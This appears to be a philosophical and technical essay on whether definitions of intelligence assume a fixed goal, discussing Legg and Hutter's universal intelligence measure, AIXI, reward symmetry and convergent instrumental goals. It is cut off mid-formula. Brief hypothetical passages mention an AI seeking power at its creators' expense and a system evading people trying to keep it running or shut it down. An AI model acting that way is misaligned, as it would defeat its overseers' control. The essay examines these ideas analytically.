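# Do definitions of intelligence presuppose a fixed goal?

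## Four ways a definition can assume a goal

Neither psychologists nor computer scientists have an agreed definition of intelligence. Many of the definitions in use, especially in research on artificial intelligence (AI), are *goal-relative*, meaning that they measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves goals. They leave open whether the goal comes from the person who runs the test or from the system itself, and whether it stays the same or changes. A system might also do well at a goal without wanting anything. People can therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about whether an intelligent machine would want things, and whether it would go on wanting them.

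A courier delivers meals by bicycle for an app. The courier is the *agent*, the one who observes and acts, and the streets, restaurants, customers and app make up the *environment*. The app pays £4 per meal. This payment serves as a *reward*, a number that the agent receives at each step (zero on most steps) and that shows how well it is doing. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The courier might give 10 to an evening that ends at nine with £40 and only 6 to one that ends at midnight with £80, so an outcome with more reward can have less utility.

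A courier might work to pay for a daughter's piano lessons. Her happiness is a *final goal*, which the courier pursues for its own sake, and the money is an *instrumental goal*, which the courier pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The company ranks its couriers by deliveries per hour. This is a *scoring goal*, which an evaluator uses to score a system whether or not the system pursues it. A *system's own goal* is an outcome that the system steers towards across different situations. Keeping the lessons going is one of the courier's own goals, because the courier takes another street when one is closed and would take another job if the app shut down, all to keep paying for them.

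### What the informal definitions share

Definitions of intelligence in terms of goals come mostly from AI research. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The word "goal" appears in none of the dictionary, encyclopaedia and group definitions, two of the psychologists' and nine of the AI researchers'. Two more psychologists used a near-synonym ("an objective", "an end in view"). The other psychologists wrote mostly about learning, reasoning, adapting and solving problems.

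In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) found an implied goal in many definitions that never mention one. They observed that most definitions tie intelligence to succeeding or profiting, and reasoned that success implies an objective of some kind. Because the definitions don't specify the objective and people's objectives vary, Legg and Hutter left it open. They defined intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula, universal intelligence, which adds up expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight.

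Some definitions are harder to treat that way. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability "to carry on abstract thinking", V. A. C. Henmon as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and Herbert Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter replied to each, but only their reply to Henmon relies on a purpose. A library holds a great deal of knowledge and nobody calls it intelligent, so knowledge must be of use for something before it counts. They objected that Terman had only moved the problem to defining abstract thinking, which is fair but has nothing to do with goals. They took Woodrow to be raising a question of time scale: a young child learns fast but can do little, while an adult can do more, so the definition has to specify how long a learner gets. That doesn't involve a goal either, unless one asks what the new capacities are for.

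Nearly all 71 definitions do need a standard of success. Learning can go well or badly, an answer can fail to solve a problem, and abstract thinking can contain mistakes. Calling that standard a "goal" also suggests that somebody has the goal, which makes it easy to assume more than the standard requires.

### Four assumptions

The word "goal" in a definition can carry any of these:

1. Someone must name a goal before anyone can judge success.
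2. The evaluator fixes which goal counts.
3. The system has a goal of its own.
4. That goal never changes, even as the system learns and reasons; it is a *stable goal*.

The definitions in the collection differ in which of these ways they assume a goal. Ricardo Gudwin held that one cannot consider an intelligent system apart from its situation, "including the goal", which requires only that a goal exist. Under Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, the tester chooses the goal. Robert Sternberg left the choice to the person, defining intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life". James Albus wrote of "the system's ultimate goal", and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of "the ends of the system", so both definitions assume that the system has its own goals. Hideyuki Nakashima held that the criteria do not exist beforehand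 and that the system acquires them as it processes information. No definition in the collection requires a goal that never changes, and the one by David Poole and his co-authors requires flexibility in the face of "changing goals".

Chess shows that a person can accept the first assumption and reject the other three. A move is good only relative to some goal, usually winning, but the examiner doesn't have to choose that goal. A strong player who is teaching a nine-year-old may want a game that lasts forty moves and leaves the child one attack to find. She plays badly by the standard used for ratings but well by her own, which few people could meet.

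Fixing the goal causes problems in testing because the evaluator then measures taste along with ability. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that in a puzzle game an AI system will probably aim only at the score, while a human player may give up points for enjoyment, so their scores are not directly comparable. The same problem arises with a child who dislikes marshmallows in the Stanford experiment, where researchers offered children more marshmallows for waiting. Evaluators still have a practical reason to fix the goal, since scores are hard to compare otherwise. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, first defined intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. To make it measurable, they replaced the novel goal with a novel standardized task that has an agreed answer key, which left the choice of goal to the tester.

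A scoring goal also doesn't have to be the system's own goal. A program that picks legal moves at random has no goal, but anyone can enter it in a tournament and score it on winning, though it will do badly. It is harder to say whether a strong program has a goal of its own. Gignac and Szodorai hold that the "goal" of a chess program is an objective that programmers put there, with no volition or desire behind it. The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered how an opponent could predict such a program's moves. The opponent could try to work from the physical state of the circuits or from the program itself, but both methods were already hopeless for the best machines of that time. The opponent could succeed by assuming that the machine had certain information and goals, and asking which move would be most rational. By "rational", Dennett meant only that the design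 was optimal relative to a goal. He added that using this method doesn't require believing that the computer really has desires, because the predictions are the same whether or not it does.

By the looser test of steering towards an outcome across situations, a strong chess program has some claim to a goal, since it heads for checkmate even from positions no one has seen before. But this applies only to its play on the board. The program does nothing to stop its operator from resigning on its behalf, whereas a human player who wants the title will object, and will also go to bed early and hire a coach. Dennett made a related point when he called the computer "a machine for playing chess, which no man or animal is". The random mover therefore establishes only the logical point that a score does not presuppose a goal of one's own. Whether any system could score *highly* over a wide range of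 tasks without steering towards any outcome is an empirical question.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists four properties that together satisfy five standard definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's. One of the four is motivation, which the paper explains as setting a goal. This is reasonable as a sufficient condition. But the paper then concludes that intelligence requires grounding, on the grounds that every property except prediction requires it and prediction alone satisfies no definition. That conclusion follows only if there is no other way to meet the definitions, and it seems a system could meet Legg and Hutter's with a goal supplied by the examiner.

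Biologists' examples show the slide in the other direction. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two readings of such behaviour. Those who take intelligence to be one universal capacity see ants and humans as solving the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that the problem exists only for an outside observer who imposes human-like goals on the ant. The pluralists are right to warn against reading the observer's scoring goal into the animal, but the observer can still score how often the ant gets home. Whether that score can be compared with a human's is a separate question.

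The last way is to assume that the goal never changes. A chess player who needs only a draw to win the title stops trying to win the game, and no one thinks she is less intelligent for it. If programmers reverse the sign of a chess program's evaluation, the same search will look for ways to lose. Legg and Hutter counted flexibility as a mark of intelligence: if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people had reworked it. The standard does have to stay fixed while a test is being scored, because redefining victory mid-game without notice would spoil the measurement, but this doesn't limit how the player's own goals may develop.

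Arjonilla and Kobayashi claim that nobody can define intelligence until someone has formally established a goal. This is hard to deny when comparing systems. We can't say which of two chess programs is better until someone has decided whether "better" means winning more games, winning them faster or being more useful to beginners. So the claim supports the assumption that someone must name a goal, but not the other three. Whoever states the goal may be describing what the system already pursues. The goal may also belong to no one, and a formal statement can include a rule for switching from one goal to another.

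A definition of intelligence may not need to name a particular goal. Legg and Hutter named none and used reward to represent all goals. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) presents a measure of the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without requiring anyone to specify the goals. But the paper also ties judgements of intelligence to how many different, correct responses a system gives across situations, and calling a response "correct" requires a standard of success. Arjonilla and Kobayashi's claim is safest in the weaker form that every definition of intelligence needs such a standard.

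### Ability and the disposition to use it

A retired grandmaster can still win chess games, though she no longer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) treats an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, and an agent keeps such a power even when not using it. A trained tennis player miles from any court still has the general ability to serve. On the traditional analysis, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This analysis places the goal in the condition "if she tried", so there must be something for her to try to do, but she need not ever try.

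Philosophers have found counterexamples in both directions to the idea that having an ability means that one would succeed if one tried. A good golfer who misses an easy putt has tried and failed, though she surely had the ability. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but cannot bring himself to choose. Lehrer's case shows that motives and abilities cannot be completely separated. Some philosophers also analyse an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, but the contrast that matters for intelligence is between ability and the disposition *to try*.

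Psychologists have mostly kept intelligence separate from motivation. Cyril Burt wanted intelligence tests to exclude a child's "zeal, interest, industry, and the like". George Stoddard, by contrast, included concentration and resistance to emotion in his definition. Gignac and Szodorai agree with Burt, since they define intelligence by maximal capacity. They cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity, which means that each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

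AI researchers now draw the same line between *capabilities*, what a system can do, and *propensities*, what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the difference a mathematical form. With a capability, more is never worse. If θ is the system's level, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the transition, the chance of success is

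σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that climbs from 0 to 1. With a propensity, too much can hurt as well as too little, so the chance of success is proportional to a product of two such curves,

σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)),

which is high between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u and falls away on either side. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the last and a timid one the first, and both may be perfectly able to do the sum. In tests on six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

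In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since extended the method to 28 propensities, including the need for achievement and the need for power. A goal-relative definition can easily make these motives part of intelligence without saying so. But propensity tests also depend on a scoring goal. Caution in the three-way gamble, for example, is a failing only if the evaluator has decided to score by average winnings.

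With the four assumptions apart, and ability apart from the wish to use it, the question whether definitions of intelligence presuppose a fixed goal divides into smaller ones:

- Where does the goal enter the universal intelligence measure, and who supplies it?
- Can a definition leave the goal out altogether?
- How do capability benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, set the goal in advance?
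- What does "intelligence" mean in the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal?
- Would an intelligent system keep the goals it has?
- Does greater capability require a system to have goals?
- Can researchers measure *goal-directedness*, the degree to which a system's pursuit of a goal of its own explains its behaviour, separately from capability?
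- How much of all this can a definition settle, and how much is left to evidence?

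## Where the goal enters the universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence mentions goals, but the formula they built from it has no symbol for one:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and the result, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence. The goal is part of μ, because each environment includes a rule for what earns reward.

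### The formula, term by term

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. A player who guesses right keeps the coins. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the money won is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

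The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of observations, rewards and actions. A computer program and a person pressing keys both fit this description. The environment μ is a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rule is computable, because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in any other kind.

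V(π, μ) adds up the rewards, so the definition has to settle how much early reward counts relative to late reward. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has about 900 and the second 936. A common solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, however, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead required that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. Each environment μ then determines how its rewards are spread over time, and therefore whether an agent does better by exploring first.

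K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the definition must also specify a universal computer to run the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*.

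The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so an environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024. Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

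The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI treats the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its initial probabilities for which environment it is in. At each step it updates them based on what has happened, considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It comes first by design, since Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI. No one can build it, because no program can compute K. Deep Blue scores worse than a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, because the learner finds something to exploit in most environments, while Deep Blue only plays chess.

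### Reward as a stand-in for goals

Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but thought its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They were interested in the kind that appears when an agent actively pursues an objective. This decision about what to measure gives no reason to think that intelligence without an objective is impossible.

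An agent needs to learn what its goal is before it can pursue it. If designers built the goal in, each agent would have only one. If they stated it in words, many systems wouldn't understand, and even a dog or a cat would understand little. Legg and Hutter therefore used a reward signal to guide the agent, as animal trainers do. They acknowledged that this makes it hard to distinguish solving a task from learning what the task is. For example, a rat that wanders about a maze may be bad at mazes, or it may not yet have discovered that there is food at the end.

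Once the measure includes reward, every agent has the same goal, to collect as much of it as possible. "So in a sense its goal is fixed," Legg and Hutter wrote. They did not think this very limiting, because they had not specified what causes the reward. A dog in training always has the same goal in the narrow sense of getting more treats, but in a broad sense its goal is to do whatever trick the trainer has chosen that day. Leike (2016) makes the same point about video games in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is always the change in the score, but the player earns it by shooting in Space Invaders and by returning a ball in Pong.

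This is a good defence against the charge that the measure tests only one skill. But only the trainer gets to choose the goal. A dog that would rather chase a squirrel than sit for a biscuit may show plenty of intelligence in the chase, yet the trainer will record only that it failed to sit.

Legg and Hutter came close to addressing this difficulty in their reply to critics. They wrote that, strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that the universe contains no notion of reward for particular agents. They considered making reward part of the agent, because in people this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. They rejected this because an agent in full control of its reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compared to taking drugs. They conceded that it would be more accurate to treat whatever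 interprets events and hands out rewards as a third part, a goal system distinct from both the agent and the environment. But they kept the goal system inside the environment because the simpler version was enough for their purposes.

The shortcut is harmless for calculating a score, but it hides the choice of how much each goal counts. If the goal system were separate, the formula would have to sum over goals as well as worlds, and its designers would have to give each goal a weight. In the formula as it stands, K(μ) determines those weights, so no one has to defend them.

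### Two buttons

An example, which is not from the literature, shows how the measure scores agents with other interests. It uses average reward per round instead of Legg and Hutter's capped total. In each of ten rounds, an agent can press a red button or a blue button. In one world, red gives a reward of 1 and blue gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The two worlds look the same and have the same weight.

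| Agent | World where red pays | World where blue pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses red | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries red, then keeps to what pays | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Tries red, then keeps to what doesn't pay | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The learner in the third row loses one round in the blue world, where its first press earns no reward. The agent in the last row learns exactly as fast, finding out from a single press which button gives a reward. It scores low because it avoids that button from then on.

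If the test included only the red world, the agent that always presses red would tie with the learner. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved a general version of this for agents and environments that involve no chance. For any agent and any single environment, there is another agent that ignores everything it observes and earns the same total by repeating the moves the first agent would have made there. So a measure of this type needs environments that reward different things, because a single fixed task cannot distinguish learning from luck.

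The result for the first two rows holds far beyond two buttons. Take any environment μ and give it a twin that produces the same observations in response to the same actions but pays 1 − r wherever μ pays r. An agent that ignores reward will behave identically in both, since nothing that it attends to differs. If it averages v in μ, it averages 1 − v in the twin. When the two have equal weight, its average over the pair is

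(v + (1 − v)) / 2 = 1/2.

If every environment has such a twin, the agent's overall average is exactly one half, whatever the agent does. By the same reasoning, an agent's mirror image, which treats each reward r as the original would treat 1 − r, scores 1 minus the original's score. This is why the last two rows of the table add up to 1.

A telegraphist who finds the game dull might tap out a word in Morse code, pressing red for dots and blue for dashes. If she taps the same word in both worlds, she averages 0.5, the same as someone pressing at random, even if she worked out after one press how to win.

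This derivation needs average reward because it would fail under Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward. An environment that never gives any reward would have a twin that gives 1 every round forever, which would exceed the cap. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, avoided this by allowing rewards from −1 to 1 and building the twin by reversing their sign. They proved that if the reference machine gives each environment and its twin the same complexity, an agent's mirror image has exactly the negative of the agent's score, and every agent that ignores reward scores 0. Without equal complexity, gains in an environment and losses in its twin need not cancel. They point out that on a sufficiently biased machine, one very simple environment that gives every agent a total of 1 could dominate the sum and make every score positive.

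Legg and Veness (2011) had already used the idea in a working test, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They estimated universal intelligence by generating random programs in a language with very few symbols and using each program as an environment. The first bit of a program determined whether its rewards kept or changed sign, so a random agent scored zero on average. They ran every program both ways, which also made the estimates more precise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the neutral score is one half. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call it natural to choose a symmetric weighting that gives a random agent that score. They add that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high.

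That raises the question of whether an agent that reliably avoids reward is stupid. Legg and Hutter called the random agent the least intelligent, at least among agents "not actively trying to perform badly", which leaves agents that do try to perform badly unranked. Alexander and Hutter compare the reward-avoider to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting every answer right. One could therefore use the absolute value of the score, so that −0.9 counts the same as 0.9. They regard the two versions as equally valid, with the ordinary score measuring performance and the absolute value measuring the ability to push reward consistently in either direction.

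Taking the absolute value accounts for an agent that wants the opposite of what the evaluator rewards, such as the reward-avoider, but the telegraphist still scores zero. Most other goals also have little to do with the reward, so an agent can be very good at pursuing them and still score the same as a coin flip.

### A weighting of environments is a weighting of goals

Because μ includes the rule for reward, K(μ) counts the bits needed to describe both the world and the goal. The same world with a more complicated goal is a different environment with a smaller weight. The chess teacher's goal of an instructive game takes a far longer program to specify than checkmate does. If it took 20 more bits, her goal would get about a millionth of the weight that winning gets, even though the board, the pieces and the opponent would be the same.

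Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor partly justifies giving simple goals more weight. An agent doesn't know at the start what earns reward and has to guess from experience, so it makes sense to favour agents that try simple guesses first. But the razor is about which explanations to believe, and it gives no reason to think that skill at simple goals is a larger part of intelligence than skill at complicated ones. Many goals people care about would take a very long program to define. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would score highly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from the senses.

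Alexander objects that simple environments dominate the measure. He argues that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but that those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score. The first claim is certain, because only finitely many programs are 100 bits or shorter. Something like the second must also be true, because the weights add up to a finite total, so some finite set of environments accounts for 99% of it. Whether the cutoff is 100 bits depends on the machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight but doubles the number of possible programs, so the longer programs together can keep a fair share of the total weight. When Legg and Veness looked at their random programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had twenty or more, and by thirty symbols many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. Alexander's objection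 is strongest when applied to one complicated goal at a time, because any particular one has almost no influence on the score.

The choice of reference machine affects all of these weights. Legg and Veness observe that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog, which is built around logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure. Alexander and Hutter suggest that someone could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments are the easiest to program. They present this flexibility as a possible advantage, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. It also means that whoever picks the machine chooses which goals matter more.

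### How far the choice of machine can go

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large, even for AIXI, without some restriction on the machine.

Their main theorem concerns AIXI's initial beliefs, which also depend on a reference machine. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, some reference machine makes AIXI follow that policy as long as its expected future reward stays above some tiny amount. To construct this machine, they gave a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They call the zero-reward state hell and the resulting beliefs a dogmatic prior.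 An agent with these beliefs never departs from the policy, so it never sees evidence that hell doesn't exist. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will keep earning a third of the available reward, while an agent that guesses at random earns half.

An AIXI with the wrong beliefs can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on someone else's version of the measure. An evaluator could also produce a low score by changing the measure instead of AIXI. Suppose AIXI's first move in the button game is to press red. The evaluator could put 99% of the weight on a world where pressing red first leads to zero reward forever and pressing blue first leads to full reward forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with blue would score at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also showed that any computable policy, including doing nothing,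 scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some version of the measure.

Twin environments would defeat the trick with the first button, because the twin would reward red as much as the original punishes it. But requiring symmetry still leaves a great many reference machines to choose from, because Alexander and Hutter's construction can make any reference machine symmetric. It requires every program to begin with a keyword that indicates whether its rewards keep their sign.

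Leike concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". One objection is that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to find a stable ranking of universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, and proved that none exists. Requiring each machine to be able to simulate a standard one with a short translation program would not be enough to exclude the contrived machines. For a dogmatic prior with a threshold of one in a thousand, the biased machine needs at most ten extra bits to simulate the ordinary one.

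Legg and Veness provide a little evidence on how much this matters in practice. They tested a random agent, a simple frequency counter, three related learning algorithms and a program that approximates AIXI. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected, with the approximation of AIXI on top. In shorter runs, that program lost its place because it was slow to learn, while the others kept their order. Changing the number of symbols, or swapping the positions of reward and observation, gave qualitatively the same results. But these were all small variations on a single machine, and Legg and Veness themselves called it one data point. So ordinary agents can keep their order when an evaluator adjusts the details of a plain machine, but the experiment could not show how they would fare on machines that make very different environments count as simple.

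### Goals that are not a sum of rewards

The courier prefers £40 by nine o'clock to £80 by midnight, but if the pay is the reward, the measure ranks the midnight shift higher. A defender of the measure could redefine the reward so that late deliveries lose their value. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that this is always possible, and that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the usual results about when a sum of rewards can represent preferences assume that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. That assumption need not hold in Legg and Hutter's measure, where what happens next may depend on the whole past.

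Wyeth and Hutter therefore extended AIXI to agents that have a utility function over whole histories instead of a running total of reward. They proved that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, roughly one where the distant future eventually stops making much difference. They also wanted a theory in which users could specify the final goal directly, because an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose to give it.

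This extension changes the agent but not Legg and Hutter's measure, which would give many of the new agents low scores. An agent that planned as well as AIXI, but had a utility function unrelated to reward and ignored the reward signal, would get the same score as the telegraphist.

The work also shows how much of a goal can depend on the zero point of the reward scale. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can repeatedly choose a safe action that gives a reward of 1 or a perilous one that has an even chance of ending everything and otherwise gives a reward of 2. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. If everything after the end counts as zero, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3. An agent that valued the end above or below zero might choose differently.

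If nothing can end the interaction, Leike notes, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so the zero point makes no difference. But it matters if the agent can leave. Alexander and Hutter observe that the agent should never quit a slot machine that pays between 0 and 1 dollars and should immediately quit one that pays between −1 and 0.

Attitudes to risk are also part of the goal. Alexander compares an agent with a cautious version of itself that stops playing as soon as it has earned a total of 1. If environments can punish as well as reward, the cautious version avoids some heavy losses but misses some large gains. He argues that which of them is more intelligent should depend on how averse to risk we are. Legg and Hutter's formula uses the expected total, so it ranks the agent with the higher average first, even for someone who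 would rather be safe.

### Which of the four assumptions the measure makes

The measure assumes that judging success requires a goal. It needs no particular goal, but every environment must include a reward rule, because V(π, μ) is undefined without one.

The measure also assumes that the evaluator fixes which goal counts. An agent can't propose a goal of its own, and whatever it achieves outside the reward signal adds nothing to its score. The evaluator also influences the score through the choice of reference machine, which determines how much each goal matters, and the use of an expected total, which determines how the measure treats risk. Legg and Hutter called their definition objective because it involves no subjective criteria. That is true of the calculation once someone has picked a machine, but much less true of the choice of machine.

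The formula does not require the agent to have a goal of its own. Legg and Hutter sometimes write as if the agent must have one, as when they describe intelligence as coming into effect once an agent has an objective that it actively pursues. But π is only a rule that connects histories to actions, so any two agents with the same rule get the same score whatever is going on inside them. Legg and Hutter accepted this consequence when they discussed the philosopher Ned Block's argument that a machine that held a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table would have no real intelligence. They answered that if such a machine had a high score, it could solve a huge range of problems, and that they did not care how it did so.

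Leike and Hutter later proved a result for AIXI that is close to Block's fantasy. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less and less, so a table that lists AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period and then repeats any single action for ever can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Nobody would attribute desires to a table, but this one does steer towards reward in a vast number of different situations, so it meets the looser test for having a goal. An agent must at least respond to reward to score above one half in a world of twins. The formula doesn't settle whether a system that people could actually build would need goals in some fuller sense.

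The measure also doesn't require a stable goal. The standard stays the same, since more reward is always better, but an environment can change which actions it rewards. Suppose that the rewarded button switches after five of the ten rounds. An agent that leaves a button as soon as it stops giving rewards will earn 9 in the world that starts with red and 8 in the world that starts with blue. Its average is 0.85 per round, so the switch reduces its reward very little.

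A change in the agent's own goal lowers its score more. If the learner in the original game loses interest in reward after round five and then does something unrelated, it earns an average of 4.5 in the first half and 2.5 in the second, or 0.7 per round instead of 0.95, even though it could still have won every remaining round. An agent can change its goal in this way under the formula, but it then counts as less intelligent.

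## Definitions that try to leave the goal out

Universal intelligence gives the telegraphist the same score as a coin toss because she cares about her message and the measure counts only reward. Several other definitions try to avoid this problem by not assuming any particular goal. Most replace it with something that looks neutral or useful to everyone, such as resources, learning, knowledge or freedom of action.

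### Getting what most goals require

An AI system whose only final goal is to make paperclips might build power stations, design better machines and fill warehouses with paperclips, but make hardly any staples. It would be unreasonable to call the system stupid for that, yet a test that measured intelligence by the number of staples made would give it a score close to zero.

A system that wanted staples would begin much like one that wanted paperclips, by building power stations and better machines. Energy, materials, knowledge and staying in operation are *convergent instrumental goals*, means that serve most final goals. One proposal is therefore to call a system intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these goals. "Tends to" refers to results over many circumstances, so one piece of bad luck doesn't count against the system. The paperclip maker and the staple maker would both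 score highly. Either would score slightly lower if it regularly wasted energy digging ditches and filling them in again.

This solves the problem with the staples, but the evaluator has only replaced one scoring goal with another. Someone still has to decide that energy and survival count, and systems whose final goals need little of either will score badly. A system whose goal was to shut itself down as soon as possible would score close to zero, however cleverly it got past the people trying to keep it running. An impatient system would also score lower, because it would make a few paperclips today instead of building a factory that would yield more only after ten years. The proposal's supporters accept such exceptions and offer it only as a rough definition.

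Another objection is that some tasks have no convergent instrumental goals. A person who answers a single maths question and then leaves has no use for a power station, but answering the question may still take a great deal of intelligence. A defender can reply that long projects matter more than single answers for intelligent agents, and that scoring answers by accuracy would make a system that gave wrong answers on purpose look stupid. Both points are fair, but the definition still provides no way to score the answer to the maths question.

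Whether something is true of "most final goals" also depends on how one counts them, and the count depends on how one describes them. The same problem arises with squares. If someone draws squares with sides chosen evenly between 0 and 2 metres, half of them will have sides shorter than 1 metre, but if the person chooses the areas evenly between 0 and 4 square metres, only a quarter will. Similarly, most goals require enormous amounts of energy if one describes goals as arrangements of matter across the galaxy, but not if one describes them as things a person might want to do this weekend.

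### Swapping the goal

An evaluator could instead give a system many different goals, one at a time, and see how many it can reach. One way to write this is

R(S) = Σ w(g) · P(S reaches g when g is its goal),

where S is the system, g is a goal and w(g) is the weight that the evaluator gives to that goal. The telegraphist would do well on this measure, because if winning became her goal, she would win.

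Like the separate goal system that Legg and Hutter considered, the measure makes the choice of weights visible. It also requires that the system's goal can be changed, so it does not assume a stable goal.

The hard part is replacing a system's goal. The paperclip maker as it stands will never steer towards a world without paperclips, so the evaluator would have to give it a different goal. This is easy when a system has a separate "goal module", such as a chess program's evaluation function. But it is hard to say what a mouse's final goals are, let alone where its brain stores them.

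Suppose a mouse in a maze has learned a value for each place. One corridor leads to nuts, worth 4. The other leads to a fork, with cheese worth 5 on the right and seeds worth 3 on the left. The mouse values the fork at 5, because that is the best it can get from there, so it goes to the fork and eats the cheese. Now suppose an experimenter changes the value the mouse places on cheese to 0 and leaves the rest of its brain alone. The mouse still values the fork at 5, so it passes up the nuts, reaches the fork and settles for the seeds. By its own new values, it gets 3 when it could have had 4.

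The experimenter meant to change only what the mouse wants but also made it worse at getting what it wants. A correct swap would have lowered the fork's value to 3 as well. In a real brain, many learned values depend on one another in this way, and nobody has a list of the changes that would leave the animal's competence intact.

The evaluator could avoid editing the system by counting a goal as reachable if the system would learn to reach it when rewarded for doing so. The result then depends on how much training the evaluator allows, so a fair comparison has to account for training. A slow learner given a million attempts may reach as many goals as a fast learner given ten.

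### Learning a new skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, built a definition around this requirement. He argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a task by programming in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so the skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill isn't, because its programmers may have done most of the work. Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks. For a required level of skill, his formula is

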